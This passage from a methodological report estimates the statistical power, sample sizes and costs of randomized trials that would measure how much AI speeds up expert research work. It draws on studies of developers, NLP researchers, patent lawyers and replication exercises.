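The methods in this section that add precision also do not correct for biased participation. Matching makes the two arms similar to each other but does not make them representative of the profession. Adjusting for baseline scores does not recover the missing data when a specialist refuses to work without AI or a participant withholds a task. A phased rollout avoids much of this selection because the company already has a list of its developers. Even in that design, Cui and colleagues' main estimate applies only to developers who took up the offer of Copilot.

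A poorly chosen outcome can make an otherwise well-designed trial misleading. In Accenture's experiment, Copilot users compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of successful builds fell by 17%. Counting only builds would have suggested that productivity had nearly doubled. Cui and colleagues suggest that the developers may have been using more trial and error. Misuse trials have a similar weakness, because they usually test only some of the routes to causing harm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

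## Is a well-powered trial of expert research work feasible?

A trial that could detect a doubling of research speed would need about 42 researchers and $0.6 million to pay them. A trial that could detect a speedup of 1.2 times, which cuts working time by 17%, would need about 600 researchers and $9 million. We calculated both estimates for 100-hour projects, with one project per researcher. They depend heavily on how much research times vary.

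We found no 2026 trial that randomly assigned AI researchers to do original research with or without AI. Our search was limited, and AI companies may have run such trials without publishing them. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about handing much of the research process to AI agents, also describes controlled evaluations as lacking and needed. It uses studies of other kinds of work as rough guides. In one experiment, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a programming task 55.8% faster, and in another study, generative AI raised the productivity of customer-service staff by 14%.

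Experiments with scientists can be large, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a global one. Original research is hard to measure because each result takes weeks.

### Why research is harder to test than short tasks

The developers in METR's trial produced a result about every two hours. At that rate, about 2,200 hours of work are enough to detect a 10% time saving, if AI affects everyone equally. If each result is instead a 100-hour project, 2,200 hours yield only 22 results, or 11 per arm. A trial of that size could reliably detect a speedup only if it were about 2.7-fold or larger. We calculated this figure by assuming that the logarithms of project times have a standard deviation of 0.8.

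Working time is also a poor outcome for open-ended research, because a researcher with a three-month deadline can always run another experiment. Trials of research therefore tend to measure quality by having experts rate the results.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a randomized trial with projects of this length. The trial randomly assigned each of 43 natural language processing researchers an idea to carry out, either from a human expert or from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers didn't know whether their idea came from a person or the AI. Each had three months to carry out the project and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. The trial randomized the source of the idea, so it doesn't measure AI uplift, but it shows what a trial of full research projects involves.

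#### Raters who disagree

Fifty-eight experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects, four or five for each. Their overall scores averaged 4.00 out of 10 for human ideas and 3.41 for AI ideas. This difference was significant when Si and colleagues treated every review as independent (p = 0.01), but not when they used one average score per project (p = 0.175). The project-level test is the right one because all the reviews of a project reflect the same idea and the same researcher's skill. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the power to confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the scores differ.

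With 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.88 standard deviations of the project scores. If two reviews of the same project correlate at 0.3, this effect is about 0.9 points on the ten-point scale, well above the observed gap of 0.6 (our arithmetic).

Adding reviews would have been a cheaper way to improve precision than adding projects. Under the same assumption, doubling the number of reviews would improve precision as much as adding nine projects. At the trial's rates, the extra reviews would cost about $9,000 and the extra projects about $25,000, or more than $140,000 if researchers earned $150 an hour. But even an unlimited number of reviewers would remove only about a third of the variance, because the rest comes from real differences between projects (our arithmetic).

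Averaging the raters' scores also doesn't help if all the raters reward the wrong thing. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, describes a trial at Bocconi University in which 1,053 first-year students solved a business case and three trained raters scored each answer. ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Training in causal reasoning made the students' ideas more diverse but slightly lowered their scores. The newsletter concludes that the rubric rewarded polished standard answers. Such a rubric would be a serious flaw in a trial of original research.

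#### A clear result for a different question

Si and colleagues did get a clear result from their 43 projects by comparing each project's score with the score reviewers had given the idea alone. AI ideas lost 1.98 points and human ideas lost 0.63, a difference of 1.35 points (p = 0.004). They explain that subtracting the earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. It probably removed little noise here, because scores before and after the project were in most cases only weakly correlated.

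AI ideas began 0.79 points ahead and finished 0.56 points behind, a change of 1.35 points. The result is clear mainly because this change is larger than either gap alone. This is good evidence that reviewers overrate AI ideas before anyone has tried them, but we still don't know whether AI ideas lead to worse research.

#### A few projects that matter most

A small share of research projects often accounts for much of the value, which an average score can miss. If one project in 20 becomes a major success and AI doubles that rate, detecting the difference would take about 430 projects per arm and cost $13 million at $150 an hour. Even if AI made no difference, a trial with 21 projects per arm would have a 12% chance of producing no major successes in either arm (our arithmetic). A trial of affordable size can therefore measure AI's effect on typical projects, but it can't show whether AI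 leads to more major successes.

### Trials of checking published research

Reproducing a published result takes hours instead of weeks and has a clear end point, so it is much easier to test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest 2026 trial we found. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each attempted ten papers, five with Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, and five without AI. Papers were randomly assigned to the two arms.

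Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it (p = 0.002). We calculate a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.7 times, using the *t* distribution because only five people took part. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did.

Five people were enough because the effect was large and each person provided ten results. But the trial gives little information about other people, especially because all five participants were co-authors. In 19 of the 25 AI sessions, the agent did everything after setup on its own, so the trial largely compares a person with an agent and only partly tests assistance. Nadgir and colleagues also had no verified correct answers, so they could measure speed but not accuracy.

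Brodeur and others (2025) compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams in a large-scale replication exercise, according to *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026). With three arms, researchers can distinguish the effect of having AI help from the effect of putting AI in charge, but each comparison uses only two-thirds of the teams. With 90 teams, for example, the minimum detectable effect is 0.72 SD between any two of three arms, compared with 0.59 SD in a two-arm trial (our arithmetic).

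The choice of outcome can matter as much as the number of participants. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes a crossover experiment by Martin-Lopez and others (2026) with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. With AI, median task completeness more than doubled, but median correctness on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. A trial that measured only output would have missed this loss of understanding, which matters in research because scientists have to explain and defend their methods.

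### How a trial of 133 patent lawyers could detect small effects

Autor and colleagues (2025) registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, that comes closer to expert research in difficulty. Patent lawyers used a specialized AI drafting tool in their daily work for three months, while a control arm worked without AI. Everyone took standardized tests soon after joining and again three months later. Each test gave them up to four hours to draft part of a patent application and edit two sample drafts. Two expert raters scored each task without knowing which arm the lawyer was in.

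The results came out in September 2026. Market Business News reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part and 91 completed the full protocol. AI raised drafting quality by 0.34 SD after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90 days. Both estimates are below 0.49 SD, the smallest effect that a plain two-arm comparison of 133 people could reliably detect.

The actual design makes this more puzzling, because Autor and colleagues planned to put twice as many lawyers in the AI arm as in the control arm, partly to ease recruitment and partly to gain users for Google's product. Unequal arms and dropout both reduce precision.

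| Analysis | Standard error (SD) | Smallest significant estimate (SD) | Minimum detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 lawyers, equal arms, one score each | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 133 lawyers, two to one, one score each | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 91 lawyers, two to one, one score each | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 133 lawyers, two to one, both tests averaged and adjusted | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
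| 91 lawyers, two to one, both tests averaged and adjusted | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

We calculated these figures from the 2.8 rule. For the last two rows, we also assumed that 40% of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between lawyers, and that seniority, firm and other facts known before assignment explain half of that 40%.

Either the trial detected these effects despite low power, or averaging the two tests and adjusting for known differences between lawyers made its estimates more precise. The adjustment would have to account for only 11% of the variance to make an estimate of 0.34 SD from all 133 lawyers significant, and about 24% for an estimate of 0.38 SD from the 91 finishers (our arithmetic).

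The trial's precision depends on details of this kind. The registration gives a planned maximum of 350 lawyers but no minimum detectable effect. With 350 lawyers, a plain comparison could have detected an effect of 0.32 SD. The two estimates are similar, which is mildly reassuring. Agreement between two separate trials would be more reassuring, because here the same lawyers in the same arms took both tests.

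The most quoted finding is also the least certain. The Signal reports that lawyers from the AI arm still scored 0.32 SD higher than the control arm on a final review task without AI. The advantage was 0.45 SD among senior lawyers, while juniors showed no average gain. If half of the 91 finishers were senior, we calculate that an unadjusted comparison of the senior and junior effects would have a standard error of about 0.45 SD, as large as the gap between them. Adjustment would reduce that error, but a trial of this size can hardly establish that only experienced lawyers learn from AI.

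The evidence on speed is weak too. *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, reports that lawyers saved about 10 minutes from a baseline of 112 at the first test, but that the result at 90 days was inconclusive. The lawyers reported their own times. Google paid for the experiment and employs six of the seven authors.

Researchers could copy the design to study AI research. Participants would do their own projects with or without AI for several months, and everyone would take the same few-hour tests, such as finding the flaw in an experiment or planning the next one. Such a trial would cost far less than one that compares whole projects, but it would measure skills that research requires, not the research itself.

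### What a trial of whole projects would cost

For a trial in which each researcher completes one project, with or without AI, the number of people needed in each arm is

n ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ / log speedup)²,

where σ is the SD of the logarithm of project times. The next table gives the number of people per arm and their total pay in both arms, for projects that average 100 hours at $150 an hour (our arithmetic).

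| Spread of log times (σ) | To detect a 2x speedup | To detect a 1.5x speedup | To detect a 1.2x speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 per arm, $0.2 million | 24 per arm, $0.7 million | 118 per arm, $3.5 million |
| 0.8 | 21 per arm, $0.6 million | 61 per arm, $1.8 million | 302 per arm, $9 million |
| 1.1 | 39 per arm, $1.2 million | 115 per arm, $3.5 million | 571 per arm, $17 million |

With a spread of 0.8, a project one SD slower than typical takes 2.2 times as long. METR's tasks varied by about this much before the adjustment for developers' forecasts. Research projects may vary more if people choose their own questions, or less if everyone starts from a similar plan. Increasing the spread from 0.5 to 1.1 multiplies the trial's cost by almost five, and a pilot with a dozen projects would give only a rough estimate of the spread.

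The costs could also be higher for other reasons. If 100 hours is the median time rather than the mean, a few very slow projects raise the mean to 138 hours and the pay by 38%. At $500 an hour, which may be closer to what top AI researchers would ask, the three trials in the middle row would cost about $2 million, $6 million and $30 million. These figures exclude computing, reviewers and staff.

Si and colleagues spent much less, about $114,000 for all 43 projects, paying $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing. The same hours at $150 each would have cost about $660,000 (our arithmetic). Participants could also keep their projects and develop them into publications, which several did. This appeals to academics who need publications, but probably less to a senior researcher at an AI company.

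#### Are there enough researchers?

About a third of participants dropped out of each of the two long trials. Si and colleagues enrolled 66 people and got 43 finished projects, and Autor and colleagues lost 42 of 133 lawyers. At that dropout rate, the three trials in the middle row would need to enroll about 65, 190 and 930 researchers.

METR's survey of technical workers had a response rate of about 2%. If researchers responded at that rate and everyone who responded joined, the trials would need about 3,200, 9,400 and 46,000 invitations (our arithmetic). That many invitations could be sent if all scientists who write code were eligible, but not if only specialists in training the largest AI models were. A company with 500 such specialists couldn't fill the 1.2x trial even if all of them agreed to join. In narrow specialties, the number of people therefore limits a trial more than the budget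 does.

An AI company could run the trial more cheaply than anyone else, because it already pays the researchers and wants their projects done. If AI doubles their speed, the main burden is the extra time worked in the no-AI arm. If 21 people in that arm each spend 100 hours on a project that would take 50 with AI, the extra time is 1,050 hours, or about half a person-year (our arithmetic). The company would still have to persuade people to give up AI for weeks, which METR found difficult even for two-hour tasks. The company would also control whether the results were released, and outsiders would want to check the data.

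A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on materials discovery appeared to report a randomized rollout of AI to scientists at a company. MIT, where he was a doctoral student, later disavowed the paper, so it should not count as evidence.

### Would a trial show whether AI doubles the pace of progress?

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use a twofold acceleration of AI progress as a yardstick. A trial with 21 researchers per arm would detect a true doubling of individual speed 80% of the time. Ruling out a doubling is harder, because the trial's 95% interval would extend a factor of 1.6 on either side of the estimate. An estimated speedup of 1.3x would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.8x (a slowdown) to 2.1x.

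The number of people needed to rule out a doubling depends on the true speedup. We calculate, assuming a spread of 0.8, that a trial needs about 38 people per arm ($1.2 million) for an 80% chance of an interval that ends below 2x if the true speedup is 1.2x, and about 121 per arm ($3.6 million) if it is 1.5x. The trial therefore costs more as the true speedup gets closer to 2x, which is when the answer matters most.

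Even a precise trial would measure the speedup of individual researchers, and their laboratory may speed up less. Suppose half of a project's calendar time is work that AI makes twice as fast, and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. The whole project would then be only 1.33 times as fast, and it could not be more than twice as fast however much AI sped up the researcher's work. A trial that recorded only hours worked would omit the waiting and show a twofold speedup.

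Colleagues also have to read and check what each person produces. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that tried to write an empirical paper with Claude, ChatGPT and other tools. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together, and members working in private AI sessions lost track of each other's reasoning. This was a pilot, so it can't show how common the problem is, but individual gains could plausibly disappear at the team level in this way. A trial can also underestimate the benefit of AI. A laboratory might set agents to work on experiments that no researcher would have had time for, and a trial that gives each person one project would miss that gain.

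Measuring an institution's output avoids some of these problems. According to La Gaceta, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026) studied an AI tool and training with 1,559 judges in Pakistan. It compared a district where one judge in five received AI and specific training with a district where none did, and estimated about 1,848 additional cases resolved a year, or 6.3% of the sample's annual average. Comparing whole districts includes any effect that judges with AI have on their colleagues.

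AI research does not have a comparable number of institutions. If eight laboratories took part, four in each arm, the minimum detectable effect would be about 2.4 times the standard deviation between laboratories (our calculation). Competitive laboratories are also unlikely to accept assignment to the no-AI arm. Measuring a laboratory's progress therefore has to rely partly on evidence from outside randomized trials.

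### Trials compared with logs, surveys and case studies

Logs cover far more work than any trial could. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. Researchers can track these figures every week as models improve, without asking anyone to stop using AI. But a log doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI, or whether anyone would have done it at all.

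Researchers use surveys to ask about that comparison directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests asking staff at AI companies how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Comparing answers across teams would show, for example, whether safety research is speeding up as much as the training of new models.

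Survey respondents may not know how much AI speeds them up, though. The developers in METR's trial reported that AI had cut their time by 20%, when tasks had taken an estimated 19% longer with it, so they overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If AI researchers made the same error, a reported doubling of speed would be a true speedup of about 1.3x (our arithmetic). We have no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with newer tools, but surveying ten times as many people would not reduce the uncertainty about its size. Changes over time in answers to the same survey are more informative, if the error stays roughly constant.

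Case studies can follow a real research question from start to finish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished papers' authors judged that they made no substantial progress on either question. These graders knew the problems far better than an ordinary reviewer would, but they also knew they were grading an AI, and their own approach to the questions may have shaped their view of a good answer.

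Two failures are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each paper is an independent trial of the agent, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate extends up to 84% (our arithmetic). The case studies are more useful for identifying where the agents had difficulty, which was in the research decisions and not in the code. They tested agents working alone, so they don't measure how much the same agents help a researcher who makes those decisions.

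The main argument for paying for a trial is that random assignment is the only one of these methods that rules out the possibility that better researchers use more AI. The price of $0.6 million is modest for evidence about a doubling of research speed. The main argument against a trial is delay. Autor and colleagues planned to end their intervention in October 2025, and their results came out about eleven months later. Research projects need months of work and then expert review, so by the time a trial of AI researchers was published, its participants would probably have stopped using the models it tested. The trial would also leave out people who refuse to work without AI.

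A small trial can still make later surveys more useful. If its participants also estimate their own speedup, researchers can measure how wrong those estimates are and correct the survey results. With 21 people per arm working on whole projects, the correction would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. With METR's 246 short tasks, the factor is about 1.2 (our arithmetic, ignoring variation in the participants' own estimates). But a correction based on short tasks may not apply to long projects, because people who judge their speed well on a two-hour bug fix may be much worse at judging it over a month of research.
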